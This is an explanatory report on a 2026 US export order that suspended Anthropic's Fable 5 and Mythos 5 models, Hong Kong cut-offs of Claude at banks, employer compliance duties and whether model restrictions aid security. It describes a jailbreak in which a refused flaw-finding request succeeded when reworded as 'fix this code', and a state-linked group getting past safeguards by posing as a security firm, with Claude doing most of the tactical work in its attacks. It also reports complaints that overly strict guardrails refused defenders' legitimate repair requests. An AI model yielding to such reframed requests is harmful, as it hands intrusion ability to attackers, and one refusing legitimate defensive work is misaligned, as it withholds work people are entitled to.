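These terms make it easy to see why Goldman kept Gemini. Its decision to keep ChatGPT is harder to explain, because OpenAI's public rule on location is about as strict as Anthropic's. Goldman's contract with OpenAI may be more permissive, or the bank may get the model through a cloud company on different terms. Or Goldman may have asked Anthropic a question it never asked OpenAI. Goldman's consultation with Anthropic is the only reported difference between the two cases, but Anthropic's answer is not public. If Anthropic said that Hong Kong staff were not covered, Goldman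 could no longer rely on the contract being unclear.

### Whether the US government had a part in it

The June 12 order cannot have caused Goldman to cut off its Hong Kong staff. Goldman did so in April or earlier, at least six weeks before the order and before Anthropic had released the two models the order covered.

JPMorgan's decision became public six days after the order, but the date it removed Claude is unknown. A bank trying to comply with Lutnick's letter would have set quite different restrictions. The order covered two models and applied to foreigners everywhere, while JPMorgan removed Claude models in general, and only in Hong Kong. Its foreign employees in London and Singapore were also "foreign persons". The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and by June 18 nobody could use the two newer ones anyway.

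Several outlets nevertheless connected the events. A Reuters report carried by The Standard, *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff FT reports* (2026), called JPMorgan's move a sign of "intense scrutiny" of the technology's use outside the United States. The Next Web placed it in the context of Washington's growing anxiety about who uses advanced American models. In American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, the consultant Theo Lau treated both the bank's decision and the Fable 5 shutdown as early signs that the AI market is splitting into geopolitical blocs. These are interpretations, and none of the reports cites anyone who said that the order had influenced JPMorgan.

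The order could still have had an indirect effect. A bank's lawyers might well reread its Anthropic contract in the week the government restricts Anthropic's products. Anthropic also forbids customers from providing access where US law prohibits it, so an export order with unclear scope would have given the lawyers another reason to be careful.

Anthropic and the government also share some fears about China. When Anthropic introduced the ownership rule in 2025, it called for strong export controls and warned about military and intelligence use. But this agreement does not show that Anthropic was following government orders, and no export rule is known to have required it to exclude the Hong Kong staff of American banks.

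Oliver Bussmann, a consultant who sits on the board of Bank of America Europe, suggested instead that JPMorgan's risk and legal teams had found Anthropic's standard license unsuitable for "Hong Kong's compliance architecture", according to American Banker. This seems backwards. The reported obstacle was that Anthropic's terms excluded Hong Kong, and nobody has pointed to a Hong Kong rule that excluded Claude. Mainland China blocks both Claude and ChatGPT, but Hong Kong has largely stayed outside those controls.

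### The Hong Kong regulator's response

Neither the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, nor the Hong Kong government immediately responded when Reuters asked about Goldman in April. The HKMA has taken no publicly known position on the cut-offs since then.

The HKMA has spoken about AI in banking more generally. The week before the Goldman report, it said that some lenders were considering extra safeguards because of changing cyber threats linked to advanced models, according to Private Banker International. The concern was that attackers could use AI against banks, not which models bank staff could use. The HKMA's latest paper, from November, dealt with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the paper, though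 smaller banks could find it hard to govern the models they use.

A supportive regulator can tell banks how to use AI safely, but it has no obvious way to make an American company serve Hong Kong. The Hong Kong businessman Bernard Chan treated the problem as more serious than officials had in public. In *Hong Kong must wake up to the cold hard geopolitics of AI*, published in the South China Morning Post in July, Chan (2026) argued that the city's position as a financial center weakens if its bankers lose tools that their colleagues in Singapore or New York keep.

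### Later cut-offs

The clearest evidence that Anthropic's regional terms have practical consequences comes from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. In early August, OKX stopped providing Claude to staff based in Hong Kong or traveling through China after its company account was suspended, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Now Finance's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude* (2026). The account was working again by the time of the report.

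OKX said that some Hong Kong employees' access might not have fully complied with Anthropic's geographic policy. The company said it would restrict their use of Claude where necessary and send their requests to other suitable models. When asked, Anthropic cited its policy against use in Hong Kong or mainland China. Judging by OKX's statement, the Hong Kong staff's access was the likely reason for the suspension, though neither company is quoted as saying so outright.

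A cautious bank would have seen this risk in the contract. The case also supports the contractual explanation over the political one, because Commerce had lifted its export controls on June 30, more than a month before OKX acted. OKX's inclusion of travelers suggests that it now considers where employees are as well as which office employs them.

Other companies have restricted Anthropic's tools for reasons unrelated to its regional list. On June 10, two days before the government's order, Microsoft blocked its employees from using Fable 5 because of concerns about data retention, FStech reports. Anthropic's retention policy for Fable 5 applied to customers everywhere.

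In July the pressure came from a Chinese employer, Alibaba, which reportedly barred its staff from using Anthropic's tools at work, including the programming tool Claude Code (PYMNTS, *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's rules already excluded Chinese companies, so the ban suggests that some Alibaba staff had access anyway.

Neither Goldman nor JPMorgan is publicly known to have restored access to Claude in Hong Kong. Under the published terms, they could do so safely only if Anthropic added the city to its list or agreed to an exception in their contracts.

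## What must a global company do when access is restricted?

A company must stop the forbidden use at once, which it can do only if it already knows where it uses the model and which employees the restriction covers. Most companies know where their staff work and who owns the business, but fewer can quickly identify which employees count as foreign persons under American export law. British and European law also limit what an employer may do with that information.

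### One company under three restrictions

Calder is an invented company that makes software for marine insurers. Its 200 employees use a hosted frontier model for programming and customer support.

- The New York office has 100 staff: 80 US citizens, eight permanent residents and 12 people on temporary work visas.
- The London office has 60: five Americans and 55 people of other nationalities, none of whom is a US permanent resident.
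- The Hong Kong office has 40: four Americans and 36 people of other nationalities.

A joint venture, 60% owned by a Hong Kong investor, employs everyone in the Hong Kong office and ten of the London staff. Calder's American parent company employs everyone else.

Suppose the model's provider applies three restrictions, one at a time. The nationality rule excludes "foreign persons," the term Lutnick used in June. The location rule excludes anyone working in Hong Kong. The ownership rule excludes employers majority-owned from Hong Kong, as Anthropic's 2025 policy does.

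| Restriction | New York (100) | London (60) | Hong Kong (40) | Total who lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 12 | 55 | 36 | 103 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ownership | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The number of people who lose access depends on the wording of the nationality rule. If it excluded every "foreign national" in the everyday sense, the eight permanent residents in New York would lose access too, for a total of 111. Lutnick's letter also covered "any destination worldwide". Read literally, it would have let the permanent residents keep access but excluded the nine Americans in London and Hong Kong, for a total of 112.

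The results also change over time. A New York programmer who spends a week in Hong Kong loses access under the location rule until they return. If the Hong Kong investor bought most of the American parent, all 200 employees would fail the ownership test, even if none of them had moved. A visa holder who becomes a permanent resident passes the nationality test from that day.

In June, Calder would have lost Fable 5 in all three offices, because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The rest of the example matters if a provider can one day keep serving users whom an order allows to have access.

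### Why nationality is the hardest test

Calder can enforce the location rule through its office networks and company laptops, and the ownership rule by checking who employs each person. Enforcing the nationality rule requires personal information that the provider does not have and that Calder may hold only in its personnel files.

Employers usually know more about their workers' citizenship than AI providers do. American employers must complete a federal form, the I-9, on which each new employee declares whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or another kind of authorized worker. Anthropic says it collects "nationality, citizenship and right to work" information from job applicants, but it has no such records for its customers' staff.

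Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said on the night of the order that people should "expect to have to prove your citizenship to use Anthropic models", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A simple identity check would not be enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licenses in most states do not show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get one. A passport shows nationality, but checking it would wrongly flag a Brazilian with a green card as a foreign person, since export law treats permanent residents much like citizens.

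ConductAtlas's comparison of Anthropic's old and new privacy policies shows that the company published the change on June 8, four days before the order, to take effect on July 8. The new clause covers checks of "age or identity". It mentions an image of a government identity document, the information on it, a photo or video of the user, and face measurements, but not citizenship. The dates and wording do not support what HSF Kramer told clients, which was that Anthropic had updated the policy while the export controls were in force, to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, "presumably in an effort to comply".

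The change also left out most of the customers who would matter to a company like Calder. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts and excludes the Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform. Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that it would look for users under 18, and in April 2026 that it was working with Persona, an identity-checking company. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote that the update was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". Still, a passport image would reveal a user's nationality, so Anthropic could unintentionally collect that information for some users.

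Even with perfect records on every employee, Calder would not know who is using the model at a given moment. If its customer-support program sends every question to the model through a single account, the provider sees one American customer, though the person typing may be a French employee in London. Software agents make the user even harder to identify. An American in New York might start an agent on Friday, and an Indian colleague in London might read its results on Saturday. If the order restricts use of the model, it is unclear which of them counts as the user.

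In its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that controlling individual logins is not enough. Companies may also have to control internal tools, agents and any system that passes requests to a restricted model. The firm notes that some of these systems automatically adopt a provider's latest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to.

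Short notice makes compliance harder. The June letter arrived at 10:21 p.m. on a Friday in London, when it was early Saturday morning in Hong Kong. Calder could not have interviewed 200 employees before the order took effect. A company that has not worked out in advance which employees may have access can only block everyone, as Anthropic did.

The letter required Anthropic, not customers like Calder, to get a license. But the export rules also punish people who knowingly help someone else break them. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, Calder would have risked punishment by letting a British programmer use a New York colleague's account.

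### When the model comes through a cloud company

Many businesses buy Claude from a cloud company instead of from Anthropic. When Fable 5 launched, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it through its Bedrock service in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm (AWS, 2026). A cloud region is a group of data centers, and a customer can often use one from another country, so a company can infer little about a user's location from the region, and nothing about their nationality.

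On June 12, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice on the outage-tracking site IsDown (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Buying through a reseller therefore did not protect customers from the order, even those whose staff were all American.

Access through AWS resumed on July 1 with some changes to the regions, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A company that had hard-coded a region in its software might have had to update the code.

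Anthropic has since made it more explicit that its own rules also apply when resellers offer its models. In September, AWS (2026) announced that the newer Fable 5.1 was a "Covered Model". Covered Models are subject to extra rules on data retention, safety review and access "wherever they're offered". A customer therefore has to read both its cloud contract and Anthropic's policies to find out who may use the model.

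### American discrimination law

An employer that carelessly sorts its staff by citizenship can break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to discriminate in hiring and firing against citizens, many permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum because of their citizenship status. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires such discrimination.

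Calder would seldom need that exception if it followed the export rules exactly, because the people the discrimination law protects are not "foreign persons". That law does not protect the 12 visa holders in New York against citizenship discrimination, but it generally protects the eight permanent residents. If Calder relied on a news report that only citizens could use Fable 5 and moved those eight out of jobs that required the model, it could not say that the law had required the move.

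The Justice Department has pursued employers for similar mistakes. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty to settle claims that it had discriminated against non-citizens in its export-compliance checks. Among other things, it had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work. In guidance that month, the department said export-control laws do not require or authorize employers to limit jobs to US citizens. Employers are safer if they ask everyone in a role the same question about their status and keep the answers separate from the I-9 check on permission to work.

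Calder also needs to avoid guessing an employee's legal status from their accent or birthplace, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin in working conditions as well as in hiring. Accent and birthplace are also poor evidence of legal status. After the order, Reuters noted that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, the researcher Andrej Karpathy and the philosopher Amanda Askell were all born outside the United States, but it could not determine whether any of them was a citizen.

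### British and European law

In London, Calder has to deal with data-protection law before it can make a list. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. A legal obligation is one such basis, but article 6 accepts only obligations under EU or member-state law. The British version likewise requires a basis in domestic law, so an order from Washington does not qualify under either.

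Asking employees for consent will not usually solve the problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers consent a doubtful basis at work because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Calder would probably have to argue that it had a legitimate interest in complying with American law that outweighed the effect on its staff. That argument is reasonable for asking a simple question about status but much weaker for keeping passport scans permanently.

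In *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, Privacy Pointers expects nationality rules to push providers toward collecting passports and citizenship papers, which would bring new duties to limit how they use and store them. Calder could avoid much of this by having its personnel department check the records it already has and give the access system only a yes or a no for each person. Neither New York nor the provider would receive anyone's nationality, although a "no" would still reveal something about it.

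Discrimination law may be the greater obstacle. Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, and a good business reason generally does not justify direct race discrimination. If a British programmer loses a useful tool while an American colleague keeps it, the British programmer has an obvious complaint. The act makes an exception for discrimination that British legislation requires, but not for discrimination required by foreign orders. Calder might argue that nationality had become a genuine requirement of the job, but relying on that argument would be risky.

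Calder could avoid the problem by taking the model away from everyone in London, including the five Americans. No one there would then be worse off than a colleague because of nationality. But Calder would be treating a nationality rule as a location rule, and would cut off people whom the order might allow to use the model.

American arms-export rules once caused the same difficulty for companies in allied countries, which had to deny some employees access to American military technology because of where they came from. In 2011 the State Department created an exemption that lets these companies instead screen employees for substantive contacts with restricted countries, such as travel or business ties. Screening takes more work than checking a passport, but it more directly addresses the underlying concern that someone will pass the technology on.

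### How other industries handle deemed exports

Chip designers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have long employed foreigners who work near technology they are not allowed to see. Many use a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may access which technology and how the organization will keep others away from it.

Under such a plan, a chip company, for instance, might keep a controlled design in a restricted folder. The company lists the engineers who may open the folder, trains them, and logs each time someone opens it. To add an engineer from a country that the controls cover, the company applies to BIS for a license. Under BIS's guidelines, the application should describe the engineer's background, the exact technology involved, and the measures that will prevent the engineer from accessing anything else. The company doesn't give the engineer access to the folder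 until it has the license.

A company that petitions for an H-1B or one of several other common work visas must certify whether it needs an export license to release controlled technology to the worker. If it does, it must promise to withhold the technology until it has the license.

Much of this would work for a hosted model. Calder could restrict the model to a list of people, log each request under a name and apply for licenses for the few foreign employees who most needed it. But the chip company knows what is in its folder, which changes little from day to day, while a model constantly produces new answers that employees copy into emails and shared documents. It is also unclear whether export controls would cover those answers, since Mayer Brown says BIS may have meant only to address the models' offensive abilities.

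Speed is another difference. A company hiring someone for a two-year project can plan around a license that takes weeks. In June, the license requirement came three days after the product's launch and covered people already using it.

### Foreign researchers at AI laboratories

The order disrupted this kind of planning most at Anthropic itself. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that many employees could no longer work with technology they had helped create. A company spokesperson declined to tell Reuters whether prominent staff born abroad would lose access.

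An AI laboratory cannot easily move these people to other work, because anyone repairing Fable 5 has to use it. A bank, by contrast, can give a programmer an older model for two weeks.

On the Sunday after the order, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote publicly to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the administration to lift the ban altogether, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), published by Just Security, argues for a narrower solution in which laboratories vet staff according to risk, so that they can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security.

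The Commerce Department's June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and the department then lifted all the controls. Axios quotes the letter as covering "deemed exports and reexports", so the exemption applied in foreign offices as well as American ones. Lutnick is not known to have set any condition about vetting these employees.

That settled the matter for only one company and two models, and Commerce has published no general rule on whether a foreign researcher may work on a frontier model. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June 12 letter, any company whose foreign employees, in the United States or abroad, develop or maintain AI systems could need licenses. It is also not public whether the limits on staff access during government reviews depend on nationality.

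A laboratory could borrow from the chip industry by separating access to the weights, which very few people need to copy, from ordinary use of the running model, and applying the strictest controls to the weights. If another order came, it could then show officials exactly which foreign employees had access to what.

### What law firms advise

After the order, law firms mostly advised companies to work out in advance what they would have to switch off. Greenberg Traurig suggests starting with an inventory of every place where the company uses a frontier model, directly or through another product. Calder's inventory might reveal hidden uses of the model in its programming tools, its customer-support program and a sales service it rents from another company. The inventory should include test systems and automatic fallbacks, since a program may switch to a restricted model when its usual one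 is busy.

Calder then needs a tested substitute for each important use. Baker McKenzie recommends building in more than one model where feasible, though it says this may be costly and inefficient. In June, Calder could have continued much of its work with Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. But that model would not have helped if Anthropic had suspended Calder's whole account, as it did to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX in August. A second provider protects against that as well. Greenberg Traurig adds that switching models still requires a legal check, because a customer contract or an industry rule may limit where Calder can send data. Calder can find such limits much more easily during a test than after it has lost access.

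HSF Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts as well as their contingency plans. A supplier will rarely promise to keep a service running in defiance of a government order, so Calder should instead ask for prompt notice, a refund for the days without service, and the right to leave if the suspension lasts. It should also check its promises to its own customers. If Calder guarantees insurers a reply within an hour and its supplier owes it nothing during a suspension, Calder bears the whole loss. Greenberg Traurig also warns that a reseller might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer stops it.

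Baker McKenzie also tells American companies to learn which of their staff in the United States could keep using a model if access depended on nationality. Calder could prepare three access groups based on legal status: one for citizens, permanent residents and other protected people, one for foreign persons with a license or an exemption, and one for everyone else. It could then keep access for 88 of its 100 people in New York instead of blocking them all. Every request, including those from agents and shared programs, would have to include the name of the person behind it. Few people should be able to see who is in which group, and Calder should use the groups only when a restriction calls for it.

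Finally, Greenberg Traurig recommends keeping records of when the company suspended access and which model it used instead. These records would help Calder answer a regulator or explain to a customer why a service changed. They should also give the reasons for each decision, because the company may have to act on incomplete facts. For example, a company might have cut off access for its permanent residents on June 12, when it had only Anthropic's summary of the order, and restored it on June 16, once the letter was public. It would want to be able to explain both decisions.

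## Do access restrictions make anyone safer, and what do they cost?

The June 2026 order probably did little to make anyone safer. The bypass that prompted it gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get from other models, and the shutdown took Mythos 5, a much stronger tool, away from vetted defenders. A restriction on a hosted model can still reduce risk under some conditions, and some models released since June come closer to meeting them.

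### The case for a pause

According to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026), the government worried that the two models' hacking abilities would be available "to people who shouldn’t have them". The day before the order, Epoch AI, an independent research group that measures AI progress, published results from an index that combines about 15 tests of hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a range of three to 13 months, at building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws, because older models were already good at that.

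Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting security flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public, and officials could not know in an afternoon how much of it Amazon's method of bypassing them would expose. If they had the model switched off and turned out to be wrong, Anthropic could switch it back on.

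A pause can also give defenders time. Britain's AISI regards the lead that closed models have over freely downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. In August, OpenAI's industry letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses. Both support buying time in general, but neither endorses the June order, which most independent security experts who spoke about it opposed.

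TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* suggests a more dramatic reason for the ban. If the report is true, it would explain why an official wanted the government's own systems hardened before the models came back. The NSA is not known to have published any finding that confirms it.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who has described what the researchers did. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they asked three Claude models to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers told it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then turned the results into scripts that test the repairs, working by hand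 in several stages. Such a script has to trigger the flaw to check the repair, so an attacker could build on it.

Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models and published the results on June 30.

| Model | Found the same flaws | Reproduced the one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not named | Yes |
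| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic wrote that "many" models found the flaws and gave three examples, so the models marked "not named" may have found them too. Every model Anthropic tested reproduced the demonstration.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but inventing it would have been risky because Amazon and the government reviewed the same evidence, and either could run the problems through GPT-5.5. Anthropic did not report how many attempts or how much human help each model had, so a weaker model may have needed more of both.

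The comparison is good evidence that the bypass gave Amazon nothing special. It is much weaker evidence about what the same technique could have made Fable 5 do on a harder target. Some of the flaws were already public, and a test that even the small Haiku 4.5 passes is too easy to distinguish a model with exceptional hacking ability from a mediocre one.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, partly answers that doubt in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He says only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, he adds, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Both experts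 campaigned against the order, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris to assess the report. CAISI would be a better judge, but its findings on Fable 5 are public only through Anthropic's account of them.

None of this applies to Mythos 5, which could attack software without a jailbreak. The order's argument for restricting that model was based on who might gain access to it.

### When restricting one model helps

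A restriction on one company's model reduces risk only if attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere, the restriction excludes the dangerous people, and defenders use the extra time it gives them.

Earlier controls on software often failed because the software was already available elsewhere. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody recalls that the United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and relaxed the rules once officials saw that they could not contain published mathematics. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact among 41 countries, added "intrusion software" in terms so vague that they covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department had to withdraw its proposed rule. Cody accepts that limits on chipmaking machines have slowed China, but says that a model is a file that anyone can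 send in seconds. That is true of published weights, but a hosted model is easier to contain as long as nobody steals the weights or builds an equivalent.

In June, attackers could easily find a substitute for what Amazon had got from Fable 5, but not for Mythos 5. The best freely downloadable model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. XBOW, a security-testing company quoted by Aspen Digital, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

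A stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, the closest public substitute. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and Cody concludes that the order did little for security while "the same broad capability" stayed on sale. This is a good objection to the ban on Fable 5, but it is weaker for Mythos 5, which scores well above GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index.

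A ban on foreigners would mostly exclude people who are honest about being foreign. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 companies and government bodies, with Claude doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and the hackers had got past the safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm.

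Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was barred from using Fable. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers, The Decoder reports. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so it would have had to collect those answers during the three days Fable was available in June or the first two weeks after Fable returned. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, perhaps because it had learned mostly from answers on other subjects. If so, Fable's safeguards may have kept Moonshot from copying the model's hacking ability.

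Defenders made little visible use of the 18 days. Federal agencies may have strengthened their own systems out of public view, but Moussouris notes on her company's blog that the White House launched its clearinghouse for software flaws in July, which was after the controls had ended. The members of Project Glasswing, who had been repairing important software, lost Mythos 5, and even the American organizations on Lutnick's list waited two weeks to get it back. AISI's argument for preparation time depends on defenders having the best closed models while attackers wait for a copy, but the June shutdown made defenders wait too.

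### The same conditions in December

By December, attackers no longer needed Mythos 5 because they could download a comparable model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it is the first freely downloadable model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks.

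Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi, the Chinese model, completed a full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. That is too few attempts to show which model is better, but their hacking abilities are clearly similar. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

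AISI thinks the lag has broadly held at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and finds a similar lag for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. If the June order were repeated now for Mythos 5, an attacker could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, tested with their hacking safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both failed on the same network. Restricting models like these could keep a rare ability from attackers for some months, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects freely downloadable models to match today's closed ones in 2027. A restriction would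 help most if it began before public release and let vetted defenders keep using the models, as Glasswing did.

The government's recent request about encryption fits the conditions better than the June order did. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to an Axios report summarized in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials fear that China could steal the results, which suggests they think China does not have them yet. Defenders also have a specific use for the extra time, because on December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to move immediately to newer encryption designed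 to withstand quantum computers.

On December 8, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Because the ban applies to everyone, Anthropic doesn't have to guess which customers are dangerous, but it also stops honest cryptographers from using Claude to test the systems people rely on.

### What defenders lost

Stamos and other security leaders published their open letter against the order on Sunday, June 14. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and 126 when SC Media counted them. The signers included at least 26 current and former chief security officers and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. They wrote that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

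Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because if GPT-5.5 can do the same work, defenders could have switched to it and lost little. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, complained that some signers had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down.

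Evidence from companies that used Mythos suggests a real but uneven loss. Mozilla said Mythos Preview helped it find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single version of Firefox, according to *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An older Claude model had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in an earlier version. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws across 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

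Some of that increase came from spending, because Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing members' searches. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages for defenders are fewer false alarms overall and better judgment about which flaws matter. Both save time for security staff, who have to check each report. In June, defenders could have kept searching with older models but would probably have wasted more effort. There is no public estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired because of the shutdown.

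Some of the drawbacks remained after the order ended. The prompts in Amazon's report worked because they were requests to repair code, and Moussouris argues that refusing such requests makes a model worse at repairs. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power.

### Businesses and researchers

Most businesses had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have depended on it, although the legal-technology company Legion told a court that it did. Doubt about whether the next American model will stay available is a more lasting harm. Stokel-Walker warns that companies, especially outside the United States, may turn to weaker tools, Chinese models or workarounds that are harder to monitor. Price is already a reason to choose Chinese models. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about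 $85 with the Claude models in the comparison.

An order could cut researchers off from their own work. Rozenshtein argues that even a narrow control on model weights would, in the long run, make it very difficult for American laboratories to secure the foreign talent they rely on. This is a prediction, and no public figures show researchers leaving or turning down jobs because of the order. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff came after two weeks, which probably limited the harm. But foreign researchers considering a job in San Francisco now have a reason to hesitate that they didn't have in May.

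The order may also have made companies warier of the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with officials about their models. Anthropic instead promised to share more, but did so while trying to restore access to its products.

### How allied governments reacted

Politicians in allied countries quickly cited the shutdown as an argument for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing infrastructure under their own country's control. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control the infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". In Britain, Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat,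 a former security minister, said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons" and criticized Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

None of these statements committed a government to buy computers, fund a model or pass a law. South Korea and the European Union still seemed to want American models that month. South Korea's science ministry signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic five days after the order, and the EU was still waiting for access to Mythos in late June. Building a domestic rival takes years, which is too long for a hospital that needs its software checked this month.

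Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Stokel-Walker that the United States harms its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure suffers because defenders cannot get the best tools. For example, an American bank that sends payments through a European network is exposed to that network's flaws.

### Emergency action or arbitrary power?

Critics object that a government that can shut down one company's product without explanation can use that power to punish its opponents. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls while "making no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", and questioned whether security was the real motive. Swire thought officials had used export law as a convenient tool and that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

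The administration answered the charge of selectivity by saying that no other model had passed the level set by Mythos. Epoch AI's results partly support this, although its ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap. Two weeks later, officials had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, so their concern was not only with Anthropic. But they treated OpenAI more gently and have never published the threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether they apply it evenly.

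Rulemaking takes months and a jailbreak can spread in hours, which justifies acting first on a credible warning. But the need for speed does not explain why Lutnick's order had no end date, or why the government still has not published its technical case. If the Washington Post is right that officials had been considering controls for weeks, they also had time to prepare written reasons. A law could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to give reasons within days. The suspension would then lapse unless an independent body agreed to extend it.

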